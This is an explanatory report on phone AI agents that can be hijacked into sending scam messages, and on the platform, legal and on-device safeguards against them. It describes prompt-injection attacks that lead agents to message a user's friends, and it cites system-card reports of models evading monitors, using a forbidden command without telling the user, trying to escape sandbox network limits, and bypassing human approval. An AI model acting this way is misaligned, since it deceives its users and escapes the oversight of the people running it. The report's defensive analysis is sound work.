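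In October 2025, WhatsApp said it was testing a monthly cap on messages that people and businesses send to others who don't reply. The company did not announce a number but expected most users never to reach it. The cap could slow a fraudster with a list of stolen phone numbers. It would do little about a hijacked agent that messages its owner's friends, because friends usually reply, and even a suspicious answer such as "Is this really you?" counts as a reply. WhatsApp has not published results showing how the cap affects scams.

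### The Doubao phone

The best-documented clash between a messenger's security controls and a phone agent involves ByteDance's Doubao Phone Assistant. It went on sale on 1 December 2025 in ZTE's Nubia M153, priced at 3,499 yuan. The first batch of about 30,000 phones sold out in less than a day, according to 钛媒体's *iPhone的生态位，被豆包手机抢了吗？*. The assistant had system permission to simulate touches, so it could operate WeChat without WeChat's cooperation.

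The next day, WeChat logged out some people who had let the assistant operate it and showed them a notice about an abnormal login environment. On 3 December, ByteDance withdrew the assistant's ability to control WeChat, according to Fu (2026) in *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”*. WeChat said it had taken no deliberate action against the assistant, which might have set off existing security controls.

Other apps reacted too. The shopping app Taobao blocked logins or asked users to prove they were human. Li and colleagues reported that two large banks told customers in their apps to turn the assistant off before continuing. TMTPost reported in *AI Assistant “Doubao” to Tighten Rules on Automated Smartphone Operations* (2025) that on 5 December ByteDance announced limits on what the assistant could do in financial apps, some games and schemes that pay users for repeated actions.

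Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a professor of computer science at SMU in Singapore, was surprised that the dispute became a full blockade so quickly and that ZTE had granted such deep access without the app developers' consent.

The dispute continued at a lower level in February 2026, when claims circulated online that the assistant had a security flaw. ByteDance's team called the claims a smear that exaggerated the risk, and said nobody had reported a flaw to it through the proper channels. It also said it had upgraded the assistant's protection, according to a summary by DoNews.

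ByteDance tried a different approach with the second phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra. On 14 September 2026, it published the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which lets an app's developer state what the assistant may do in the app. The phone had received network access approval in China on 1 September (TechNode's *Nubia’s Doubao-powered AI agent phone clears network access approval*, 2026), and it went on sale to the public on 16 September.

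Developers can refuse all automation of their apps by ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant, or only certain actions, such as taking screenshots, simulating input or changing content, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026). For the first 30 days, the assistant did not operate third-party apps unless their developers had agreed. After that, ByteDance planned to give it access to apps whose developers had not answered, in stages according to risk. ByteDance would always respect a refusal, and developers could change their answer at any time.

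The public rules did not prevent another clash. On 24 September, owners of the new phone began reporting that Tencent's game *Honor of Kings* had logged them out or briefly banned them for using a third-party tool. ByteDance apologised the next day and said the assistant had not operated the game. According to GeekPark's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026), journalists later found in tests that the game flagged the phone even with screen automation turned off, which means the detector had penalised people for the phone they owned.

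The 30-day period ended on 14 October, and ByteDance published a list of apps that had refused, which grew to 155 during the day. Tencent accounted for 66 of them (including WeChat and QQ), Alibaba for 23, the video company Kuaishou for 14 and the delivery company Meituan for 11. People can still open these apps by hand, but the assistant can't use them. It therefore can't message anyone's WeChat friends, even if an attacker manipulates it.

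### Security or competition

Platforms have good security reasons to refuse phone agents. A social app holds private conversations, and an agent may read too much or send something by mistake. 吕 (2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, lists further reasons for other kinds of app: false orders and disputed refunds in shopping, identity checks in banking, and cheating in games. GeekPark adds that nobody has settled who pays if an agent sends the wrong message or a thief uses it to take money. Every agent in the prompt injection tests was vulnerable, which supports the concern about security.

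WeChat's claim that existing controls caused the logouts is also plausible. Its system reacted within a day, and simulated touches from a new kind of phone resemble what fraudsters' software does. The later problem with *Honor of Kings* shows that Tencent's controls can react to the phone even when the agent is idle. The logouts therefore did not require a decision by anyone at Tencent in December, though someone may have made one.

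Critics see a fight over customers. Dingjiao One's *被半个互联网拒绝，豆包手机有解吗？* (2026) argues that when a user tells an agent to order dinner, the delivery app still fills the order but loses much of its influence over what the user buys, because the user doesn't look at its advertisements or recommendations. According to Sacks, Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University told a forum that the phone had taken a bite out of someone else's cake. Tencent and Alibaba gave no reasons for their refusals.

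The list of refusals fits this explanation well. It includes a music app and the AI assistants DeepSeek and Kimi, which compete with Doubao but don't connect people to their friends. GeekPark found that platforms that earn money from the time people spend in the app tended to refuse, while those that depend mainly on orders tended to wait. Most large state-owned banks had not refused by mid-October, although banks have more reason than most to fear fraud. That doesn't mean they had agreed, and a bank can still block the assistant through its own controls.

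Tencent's own plans also complicate the security argument. In June 2026, WeChat began a small test of an assistant, Xiaowei. DoNews's *微信AI，能避开豆包手机的窘境吗？* (2026) reports that it can summarise friends' posts and public articles, write to a friend, and send that friend a red packet, a gift of money. Xiaowei therefore reads other people's text and can send messages and money, which is the same combination that makes outside agents risky.

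Tencent can reply that it controls its assistant, Xiaowei. It can record which messages Xiaowei wrote, limit them and turn the function off for everyone within minutes, but it can't do this with an assistant that ByteDance runs. Both explanations are probably true, and they apply to different apps. Security is a strong reason to keep an outside agent from sending WeChat messages, but it hardly explains stopping one from choosing a song.

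China Business Herald's *对豆包“说不”* (2026) quotes Chen Xiaohua, executive director of a research institute, who thinks the argument about privacy and data reflects a deeper struggle for control of the next entry point to the internet. ByteDance has its own interests in this struggle. Its assistant supports ByteDance's apps by default, and Dingjiao One notes that an agent that chose products for people would also threaten the advertising income of Douyin, ByteDance's video app.

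### Phone farms and the cost of blocking everyone

Fraudsters also automate phones. In a phone farm, one operator runs many accounts on a collection of phones, or of simulated phones in a data centre. Human Security, which sells protection against bots, bought a phone farm kit and took it apart. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the findings.

Operators can buy the hardware for a phone farm in ordinary online marketplaces or rent phones in the cloud by the month. The control software comes with manuals and customer support. AI writes the automation from a plain request and talks with victims, so the operator doesn't need to know how to program or speak the victim's language. Human Security, a cybersecurity vendor, estimated that $2,790 a month would be enough to run a scam operation. This estimate does not show how many people have set up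 such a farm.

A phone farm and an honest user's agent can both read the screen, choose the next action with a language model and simulate a touch. If a platform allows automation without conditions, the farm's activity becomes harder to detect as more honest people use agents. Blocking everything that looks automated shuts out people who use agents for ordinary tasks, such as sending a dinner invitation, and may also shut out people with disabilities who use similar software to operate their phones.

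Account history helps with part of this problem. A farm's accounts are often new and are used to message strangers, while an honest agent's account has past activity and real friends among its contacts. Checking history fails when a criminal takes over an old account or the agent that uses it. A hijacked agent uses the same account, phone, contacts and software as an honest one, and the only difference may be what it writes.

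The penalty also affects how harmful an error is. A permanent ban is right for a farm's account but very harsh for someone whose agent followed a stranger's instructions. A platform could instead hold outgoing messages and ask the owner about them. Answering would take an honest user a few seconds, but the platform would have to ask in a way that the agent can't answer on the owner's behalf.

### Telling an agent from a person

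Researchers have tried for years to recognise software by how it moves the cursor. In *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse* (2022), Acien, Morales and colleagues compared real mouse movements from 58 people with artificial ones of varying realism, 15,000 movements in all. Their detector was right about 93% of the time on average when given a single realistic artificial movement. The study used only mouse movements, and the artificial ones did not come from AI agents, so accuracy for taps and swipes on a phone could be higher or lower.

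A detector with 93% accuracy would make many errors on a large platform. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents operate 10,000 of one million sessions and people operate the rest, and that the detector is right about 93% of each group. It would miss 700 agent sessions and wrongly flag 69,300 human ones.

| | Sessions | Flagged as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| An agent operates the app | 10,000 | 9,300 |
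| A person operates the app | 990,000 | 69,300 |

Only about 12% of the flagged sessions would involve an agent. A platform would do better in practice, because it can watch many movements before it decides. If this reduced both error rates to 0.1%, the detector would find 9,990 of the agents and wrongly flag 990 people.

Even a detector that found every agent session would not distinguish scams from honest use. If ten of 10,000 agent sessions were following an attacker's instructions, a platform relying on that detector would have to block 9,990 honest sessions to stop the ten scams. Detecting automation is useful against phone farms, where the automation itself breaks the rules. When an account's owner has permitted an agent to act, the platform needs to know what the agent is doing and whether the owner wanted it.

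Detection has worked less well in products than in the laboratory. Chinese banks could not distinguish the Doubao agent's actions from the user's, and the game *Honor of Kings* penalised players even though their agent was switched off.

### Interfaces, identity and separate limits

Platforms could avoid much of this guesswork if legitimate agents could identify themselves as software instead of having to pass as people. Existing proposals and products for doing this take three main forms, which a platform can combine.

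| Approach | What the platform gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Official interface | It decides which functions an agent can use and sees each use | It can give agents too little, or favour its own |
| Declared identity | It knows which actions came from an agent | Criminals won't declare theirs |
| Separate limits for agents | It can restrict an agent without restricting the owner | It must first know which actions came from the agent |

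StepFun, a Chinese AI company, took the first approach with the STEPX Neo, an early version of a phone that it released on 12 October 2026. Its assistant uses only functions that apps have opened to it, and does not read the screen or simulate touches. Dingjiao One reports that nearly a hundred companies agreed to work with it, including Alipay, Meituan and the ride-hailing company Didi, all of which had refused Doubao. The drawback is that each company decides what the assistant can do. Meituan opened its errand service but not food delivery, and WeChat is not a partner.

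WeChat uses a similar method for services inside its own assistant, Xiaowei. A service joins only if its developer and the user both consent. Developers of simple services can switch on access with a button, while those in shopping, medicine or government have to apply and define the functions the assistant may call. Xiaowei can fill in a coffee order, but the customer confirms it and pays by hand. Tencent is also working with phone makers such as Honor to let their assistants call some WeChat functions with permission, according to Fu.

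If agents sent messages through an official interface, a platform could see that an agent is the sender and refuse requests outside the permitted functions. For example, it could let agents answer an open chat but not start forty new ones. The interface would not help agents spot scams, however, so an agent misled by a group message could send a fraudulent reply through an official function as easily as through the screen.

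Declared identity means that the agent, or the phone it runs on, tells the platform that software is acting. On the web, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent adds a cryptographic signature to its requests, so a site can check where they come from. A phone agent that taps the screen can't use this method directly, because the messaging app sends the request. The phone's operating system would have to report which touches came from an assistant. It has this information when the assistant works through the system's own tools.

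If most legitimate agents identify themselves, a platform can treat undeclared automation as suspicious without punishing many honest users. This could make phone farms easier to catch, even though fraudsters would not declare them. It works only if declaring an agent brings no penalty. Otherwise, the makers of legitimate agents would have a reason to hide them, and the platform could not reliably tell them from phone farms.

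SAEP works in the opposite direction, since the app states its rules and the agent is supposed to follow them. It gives developers a clear way to refuse, but it relies on ByteDance to honour the refusal. A criminal's software would ignore the refusal, and the protocol does not help the app recognise such software.

Separate limits for agents and their owners are especially useful against hijacked agents. A platform might let an agent write to five chats a day (an illustrative number) without the owner's approval, while letting the owner write to everyone. The limit would hold even if the agent were hijacked, because the platform's code enforces it. A low enough limit could also end a chain of scam messages, as the worked calculation showed. The platform would have to count the members of group chats as well as the chats.

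Which approach wins may depend on money. Reddy of SMU suggests that apps could make up for lost advertising by charging for access to their interfaces and sharing revenue with agent makers. That might persuade a delivery company, but Dingjiao One argues that it would not persuade WeChat, because money can't replace control over people's relationships and payments.

### Whose permission counts

An agent's owner may allow it to send messages that the messaging platform's rules forbid. WhatsApp's terms, for example, prohibit automated and bulk messaging. Whether the owner's consent is enough depends partly on computer crime law, and the most important recent US case concerns shopping.

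Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop in the user's Amazon account. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled that order on 4 August (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

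Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. To win, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The judges concluded that Amazon was unlikely to prove the access. Their reasoning depended on how Comet works:

1. The user asks the assistant to find or buy something.
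2. The browser on the user's computer requests the page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions.
4. The assistant carries out the instructions in the user's browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court treated the assistant as a tool and the user as the person who accesses Amazon's computers. A similar claim under California law failed for the same reason. The court also found that the ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

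Amazon called the assistant "uniquely reckless" and asked the full court to reconsider, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the district court, where Amazon could still win with better evidence because the appeal concerned only the temporary ban.

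An older case, about a company called Power Ventures, is closer to messaging. Power ran a website that let people manage several social networks in one place. With its users' permission, it also had promotional messages sent to their friends on Facebook. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit held that the users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook told Power to stop. Amazon relied on this decision, but the judges found that neither that decision nor the cases Perplexity cited quite fitted Comet. One difference is that Power reached Facebook from its own computers.

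A phone agent that takes screenshots and taps the screen resembles Comet, because the messaging app on the user's phone contacts the platform. An agent that runs on its maker's servers and connects to the messenger from there looks more like Power. If other courts follow the same reasoning, two agents that send identical messages could have different legal positions because their software runs in different places.

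The ruling mainly makes it harder to treat the maker of a locally running agent as a hacker. It doesn't require platforms to allow agents. Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service, and a messenger could likewise suspend an account that breaks its terms or block an agent by technical means. On a messenger, this leaves the user more exposed than the maker, because the user has agreed to the terms and has an account to lose.

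In China, the dispute has so far depended on industry rules and the platforms' own power to block. A standards committee published guidelines on 1 December 2025, the day the first Doubao phone appeared. Under the guidelines, agents must not get around an app's verification by simulating a user, Li and colleagues reported. The committee also called for dual authorisation, in which the user and the app both agree, but acknowledged that a reliable system will take time to build. SAEP goes partway towards dual authorisation, although it eventually counts a developer's silence as consent.

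Neither the American ruling nor the Chinese guidelines settle what happens when an attacker controls the agent. The Ninth Circuit assumed that the assistant acts at the user's direction. A woman whose agent sends forty scam messages while booking a taxi directed none of them, and a court could well decide that the attacker, not the woman, accessed the messenger's computers. The platform would still see only her account, and its terms may let it suspend her before anyone knows who gave the instruction.

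## Safeguards in the agent, on the phone and for the recipient

Several safeguards can stop a scam that arrives in a chat from spreading through an agent to the user's friends. A filter may catch it before the agent reads it, or the agent may refuse to follow its instructions. If both fail, the phone can still block the outgoing message, or the friend may recognise it as a scam.

### Filters and training against injection

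Developers make models more resistant to prompt injection by attacking them during training. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, the automated attacker that also found the self-replicating prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, states that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in GPT-Red's tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from one in 27 to about one in 480.

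At a rate that low, agents would add almost nothing to the scam's spread. In the worked calculation, an agent that received the scam had a 40% chance of sending it on, and R was 2.19. Lowering that chance to 0.21% reduces R to 0.20, about the same as if nobody had an agent.

Criminals may do better than GPT-Red, which supplied attacks for both the training and the test. Many people also use a weaker model than Astra. On 7 October, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users GPT-6 Sol and other users GPT-6 Luna. According to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and Luna 95.80%, so attacks on Luna succeeded 20 times as often as attacks on Astra. Luna let through 4.20%, slightly more than the 2.94% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, although OpenAI may have changed the test in between. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent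 Risks* points out that such percentages measure successful attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

Anthropic adds two filters outside the model. A scanner inspects what a tool returns, such as a web page, before the model acts on it. In a setting called auto mode, another program checks the action the agent is about to take and can block it. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1, as reported in Anthropic's September 2026 system card.

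| Setting | Without the filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer screen | 0.07% | 0.07% (scanner only) |
| Using a web browser | 2.64% | 0% (scanner and action check) |
| Writing code, older automated attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% (scanner only) |
| Writing code, stronger automated attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% (scanner only) |

The zero successful attacks in the browser test overstate how well the safeguards work. Anthropic's attacks were originally written for an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the attackers had no chance to adapt them to the filters. The test also had only 110 scenarios, so up to about 3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. After a similar result in July, when no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

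The last two rows show that the results depend heavily on the attacker. The model and the 40 coding tasks were the same, but the stronger attacker had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. It had also practised on those tasks and had 200 attempts at each, which a fraudster writing to a stranger's phone would not have.

The security company Gray Swan tests models from several developers with injections from public contests, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta took part in that work, and Gray Swan sells tests of this kind. In the version Anthropic reports, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases and against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash in 9.2%. For most other companies' models, the rate was between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when it operated a screen, as many phone agents do. Attacks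 then succeeded in 4.1% of cases, compared with zero when it used software tools.

These scores also go out of date. Anthropic reported a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 in July. By September the rate was 4.8% on a version of the test with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

One safeguard can weaken another. If a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possibly involving hacking or dangerous biology, an older model answers instead. In the browser test without the injection filters, 21 of the 29 successful attacks were against these older models, which handled only about 16% of the attempts. A phone assistant that passes simple tasks to a smaller model could have the same problem, because an attack only has to work on the weakest model that processes it.

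Models that guard more strictly against prompt injection sometimes reject legitimate text. According to 鲍, OpenAI found that its GPT-6 models sometimes mistook obstacles in a test for prompt injections. A phone agent might similarly ignore a real notice that a restaurant has moved.

Resistance to injection doesn't protect against malfunctions or ordinary scams that the agent believes. A check on outgoing actions could catch both if it can detect that the message is wrong. OpenAI runs a monitor of this general kind whenever Astra uses tools, to look for behaviour its developers did not intend. In tests where OpenAI asked Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded.

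### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Another approach is to assume that some injections will fool the model and to design the agent so that they can't change what it does. Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published such a design, CaMeL, in 2025. It would handle the taxi errand like this:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find the address in the chat, then book a taxi to it.
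2. A different model reads the chat and returns the address. It has no tools, so it can't send or book anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of information came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks fixed rules, for example whether text from a stranger may go into a message to someone else.

The hidden instruction in the group chat can't add forty messages, because the program has no step for sending them. It could still make the second model return the wrong address, though. An agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

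That is a modest drawback, but the test used software tools. Planning is harder for a phone agent that works through the screen, because its next tap often depends on what the next page shows. CaMeL also handles requests such as "do whatever my sister asked" poorly, because the instructions to follow are in the message.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, also from 2025, is simpler. Unless a person supervises it, an agent should have at most two of these three abilities within one session: reading untrusted text, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing something or communicating with the outside world. The rule builds on Willison's warning about agents that combine all three.

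The taxi errand breaks this rule even if no message goes to friends, because the agent reads a group chat, can access private conversations and books a car. The user would therefore have to approve the booking. For an agent that answers messages all day, nearly every reply would need approval. The rule has no success rate of its own, because in these cases the protection depends on the judgment of the person who approves.

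### Asking the user first

A confirmation step pauses the agent until the user agrees. Before the agent sends a message, this step should show the exact text and every recipient, taken directly from the outgoing message. If the agent's model writes a summary instead, a misled agent could describe forty scam messages as "sharing the address with friends".

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of permission requests, according to an Anthropic figure cited by the security company Penligent. Anthropic connects this with approval fatigue, in which people agree out of habit because the requests keep coming.

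Someone who read every request carefully might also accept 93% of them, because most requests from a coding agent are probably harmless. The figure therefore doesn't show how many people approve without reading, or what share of harmful requests they refuse, which is what matters. Anthropic has nevertheless moved away from constant approval requests, and auto mode is now the default in Claude Code.

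Even careful readers can approve the wrong thing if someone has misled them about what they are approving, as in SafeBreach's attack on Gemini and the Tokyo PayPay case.

Users would probably pay more attention if the agent asked them to approve fewer messages. An agent that sends 30 messages a day, two of them with links, could ask about all 30 or only the two with links. Asking only about links would let the other messages go out unchecked, so those need a different limit.

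### Why hard limits are different

A developer can tell a model never to message more than five people, or write a program that blocks messages to a sixth person. The model processes the instruction along with the rest of its input, so an attacker's text could lead it to exceed the limit. The attacker's wording can't affect the program's limit because the program doesn't process that text.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes both kinds of restriction. A nearly finished version of the model had clear instructions not to use a certain kind of command to fetch web pages. When the permitted method failed, the model's reasoning mentioned the rule but concluded that it couldn't apply to this case, and the model used the command without telling the user. An earlier version, running in a closed-off environment, tried to get around the network restrictions to search the web. The attempt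 failed because the environment had no gap that the method could exploit.

Nobody had attacked the model in either case. Such behaviour was rare, at less than 0.01% of the activity that Anthropic monitored, but a phone agent might send messages thousands of times a year. Anthropic also found that the model behind Fable 5.1 was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass a requirement for human approval. The approval step therefore has to be a hard limit too, so that the agent cannot tap the "approve" button itself.

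Hard limits worked elsewhere as well. A sandbox stopped the worm among OpenClaw agents, and a coded limit stopped the Atlas agent from completing a purchase itself, although Amazon's own assistant then placed the order. A hard limit can fail in this way because it covers only the actions its programmer thought of. A program can also count recipients reliably, but because it can't judge meaning, it can't reliably tell a request for a loan from a joke about one.

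### Limits on the phone

The phone's operating system could apply hard limits to an agent's messages. Nobody seems to have published a test of how much these limits reduce scams sent by agents, so the table describes what each limit should do.

| Limit | What the phone would enforce | Cost to the user | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading without sending | The agent can draft a message, but only the user can send it | The user has to send every message | A scam that the user believes |
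| Approved recipients | The agent can write only to people the user has chosen | Anyone new needs a manual step | A scam sent to those people |
| Cap on new recipients | The agent can write to only a few new people an hour | Invitations take longer | A slow broadcast |
| Delay with undo | Messages wait where the user can cancel them | Urgent replies arrive late | Messages that nobody checks in time |
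| Stop button | One press ends the task and withdraws the agent's access | A booking may be left half finished | Messages that have already gone out |

Separating reading from sending gives the strongest protection, but it is hard to do with current products. An agent that can tap anywhere in a chat app can also tap "send", so the phone would have to block that button for the agent. On iPhones, Apple would have to add the restriction, since a messaging app can't let Siri draft messages without also letting it send them.

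Permissions could also depend on the task. Deivasigamani and colleagues propose that an agent should take only the actions the user's request needs and refuse unrelated moves into other apps. For the taxi errand, the agent would need permission to read one chat and book one car, but not to write to friends.

Android's Contact Picker could help with approved recipients. It lets the user share individual contacts with an app instead of the whole list, so an agent could ask for only three friends. According to Google, apps on Google Play that don't need broad access to contacts have had to use the picker since 28 October 2026. It wouldn't protect the contacts inside WhatsApp or another messenger if the agent can see that app's screen, so the phone would also have to check the recipient before each message goes out.

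An hourly cap is weak by itself. At five new people an hour, a hijacked agent could still reach all forty friends in eight hours, while the user slept. The cap works better if an agent that reaches it has to stop until the user unlocks the phone and approves more. Everyone in a group chat has to count toward the cap, as with a platform's limits.

Gmail can already hold a message for up to 30 seconds so that the sender can cancel it. That suits someone who notices a mistake just after pressing "send", but an agent's owner may not be looking at the phone when it sends a message. A ten-minute delay with a notification would give her a better chance of stopping it. She could exempt replies to a taxi driver, who can't wait that long.

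A stop button has to work regardless of what the model does, so it should end the agent's program and withdraw its permission to send messages. Typing "stop" into the chat only gives the model more text to interpret, and the model may not process it until it has finished the current step. If the agent runs on a computer or in the cloud through a linked account, switching off the phone may not stop it. The owner then has to disconnect the linked device in the messenger's settings.

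### Google's rules on accessibility access

Google restricts one of the main ways for outside developers to build phone agents. Its *Use of the AccessibilityService API* prohibits apps from using the accessibility service to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions", which is what most phone agents do. The clarified rule took effect on 28 January 2026. Google said it was needed because such apps can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge.

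The policy still allows fixed automation, in which an app follows a script that a person has written, such as "if this happens, do that". A script can also pass on a scam, for example by forwarding every message from one chat to another, but a hidden instruction can't give it new recipients or a new task.

Verified tools for people with disabilities are exempt and may act on their own if that serves their main purpose. A general voice assistant doesn't qualify, even if it helps some users who can't easily use their hands. This keeps the exemption from becoming a loophole, but someone with a motor impairment may have to do without an agent that would suit them better than a specialised tool.

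The rule applies to apps on Google Play but not to software that people install from elsewhere. Agents can also operate apps in other ways. Gemini uses a separate Android framework, and ByteDance's Doubao assistant had a permission from the phone's maker. The rule mainly hinders rivals without such an arrangement, so it gives Google a commercial benefit as well as a security one.

Android can enforce a stricter version in Advanced Protection Mode, a setting for people who want extra security. Android Authority's *Android's Advanced Protection Mode now targets your favorite customization, automation apps* (2026) found that Google was testing a feature that stops users from granting accessibility access to apps that aren't accessibility tools and revokes that access from those that already have it. Malwarebytes' *Google cracks down on Android apps abusing accessibility* (2026) reported a month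 later that the feature was live. This is a hard limit, but it protects only people who turn the mode on, and they also lose harmless automation apps.

### Would a label help?

If a scam message gets past the phone's safeguards, the recipient has to recognise it. With a label such as "Sent by Anna's assistant", Anna's friends would know that she may not have seen the message. The phone or the messaging app should attach the label, because a misled agent could leave it out.

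A label might also make people trust honest messages less. In a 2019 study by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, people judged Airbnb hosts by their profiles. When participants believed that AI had written some profiles and people the rest, they trusted the hosts with AI-written profiles less. The difference disappeared when they thought all the profiles came from the same kind of writer. In a 2023 study of chats by Jess Hohenstein and colleagues, people rated a partner more negatively if they suspected the partner of using AI-suggested replies, although real use of those replies made partners seem more cooperative.

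Neither experiment involved scams or close friends. Still, friends' chats will contain a mixture of human and agent messages for years, and Jakesch and colleagues found the loss of trust under that condition. A label would therefore probably reduce trust in honest agents somewhat. This hardly matters when an agent sends a dinner address, and when it asks for money, more doubt is useful even if the request is real, because the friend can phone and check.

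Recipients would soon stop noticing labels that appeared on every message. A messaging app could reserve them for messages that the user hasn't personally approved, or make them more prominent when the message contains a link or a request for money. Even then, a missing label would be little proof that a message is genuine, because a criminal who steals an account and types the messages by hand wouldn't trigger one. Recipients who had learned to look for labels might trust those messages more.

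### Scam warnings and a second channel

Google announced more scam protection for Android in October 2026, much of it aimed at strangers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*). An optional setting in Google Messages uses a cloud version of Gemini to look for signs of fraud in conversations with unknown senders. New warnings also give people more time and information before they open links from numbers outside their contacts, but a message from a friend's phone would trigger neither feature.

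Other additions could help more. On supported phones, a smaller version of Gemini checks unfamiliar links before the user opens them. It examines the link itself, so the check need not depend on who sent it. Google also plans to extend scam warnings in chat notifications beyond its own Pixel phones later in the year. These warnings appear before the user opens a supported messaging app. Pogorelec gives no figures for how many scams any of these features catch or how many legitimate messages they flag.

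Android will also stop apps from secretly turning on call forwarding, which fraudsters use to intercept login codes. The protection is due on Pixel and some other phones from early December. It makes accounts harder to take over but has no effect on an agent that is already inside one.

The most reliable check is to contact the friend another way, such as by calling a number the recipient already had, which takes an honest friend a minute. Replying in the same chat is a poor test because the agent or a thief may answer. Asking about an old holiday is also a poor test if the answer is in the chat history.

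Calling the sender works less well when an agent has passed on a scam in good faith. Suppose the man whose agent shared the water company's refund offer gets a call from his mother. He may say the message is real, since he asked his agent to share important news and believes the offer himself. His mother would have to check with the water company as well.

### One policy worked through

Suppose a user sets three rules. The agent may reply to anyone who has written to her, it may start conversations with three approved contacts, and it needs her approval for any message with a link or a request for payment. The phone enforces these rules, and she gives approval on a screen that the agent can't operate.

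| What went wrong | What the policy stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker has hijacked the agent | Messages to most of her contacts, and links she doesn't approve | A scam without a link, or private details sent back to the attacker |
| The agent has malfunctioned | Messages to people chosen at random | A flood of messages to approved contacts, or an endless exchange of replies |
| The agent believes a scam | Posting the scam's link without asking her | A scam she also believes, or one that uses a phone number instead of a link |

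In the taxi errand, the hijacked agent tries to send a link to forty of the user's friends. If ten people have written to her that day and none is an approved contact, it can send the link to 13 friends. The phone also asks her to approve the link, which should look odd during a taxi booking. Even if she approved it every time, R in the earlier calculation would be only about 0.28, because each contact added an average of 0.0219 new senders.

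The injection arrived in a group chat, where a "reply" would go to every member, so the policy should let the agent send only private replies without approval. The policy also weakens over time. If ten more people write to her each day, the hijacked agent can reach 53 people by the fifth day, more than the 46 needed to keep a chain going. A daily cap on recipients would prevent this, as long as the agent has to stop when it reaches the cap.

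The rule on payment requests is only partly a hard limit. A program can find a web address or an account number, but "Could you help me out until Friday?" contains neither. A language model would have to judge that sentence, and it could be wrong. The attacker can also split the scam into two steps. The agent sends a harmless-looking "This is my new number", and the next day a person uses that number to ask for money.

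The policy would have stopped Chris Boyd's OpenClaw agent from writing to contacts at random when it malfunctioned. His wife would probably have been an approved contact, though, so she could still have received hundreds of messages. A limit of, say, 20 messages an hour to any one person would deal with that.

The good-faith relay is the hardest to stop. Before the man's agent posts the refund link to his family, the phone asks him whether he wants to share it, but the question helps only if he recognises the scam. A better prompt would also show where the link came from, for example "from an email by a sender you have never written to".

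The user loses little in ordinary use. Her agent can still answer friends and write to her family on its own. It has to ask before it contacts a plumber or sends party invitations, but many people would want to see those messages first anyway.

### After an agent has sent scam messages

The user should first stop the spread, then help the people who received the messages, and only then repair the agent.

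1. **Cut off the agent's access.** End its task and withdraw its permission to use the messenger. If it works through a linked device or a web session, log that out from the phone. Don't ask the agent to clean up, because it may still be following the attacker's instructions.
2. **Warn recipients by phone or in person.** The Hokkaido police's advice on hijacked LINE accounts applies here too. Begin with anyone who has replied, and ask one member of each group to warn the rest.
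3. **Help anyone who has acted on the message.** A friend who paid should call the bank at once, while the money may still be in the first account. One who entered a password should change it, and one who approved a new device should remove it.
4. **Save evidence, then delete the messages.** Take screenshots of the scam and keep the agent's record of what it read and did. After that, delete the messages for everyone, so that people who haven't opened them can't fall for them.
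5. **Check the user's own accounts.** The agent may have given away login codes or private messages. Look for unfamiliar devices, new forwarding rules and payments, and change important passwords on a device that the agent can't control.
6. **Report what happened.** The messenger may otherwise treat the owner as a spammer, and the agent's maker may be able to protect other users. If someone has lost money, tell the police too.
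7. **Clean the agent before using it again.** Delete its memory, scheduled tasks and recently created files, and remove the message that misled it. In the OpenClaw experiments, malicious instructions survived five restarts, so turning it off and on is not enough. Add-ons also need checking: Wang and colleagues cite a count by Cisco in which 26% of about 31,000 public agent skills had at least one vulnerability.

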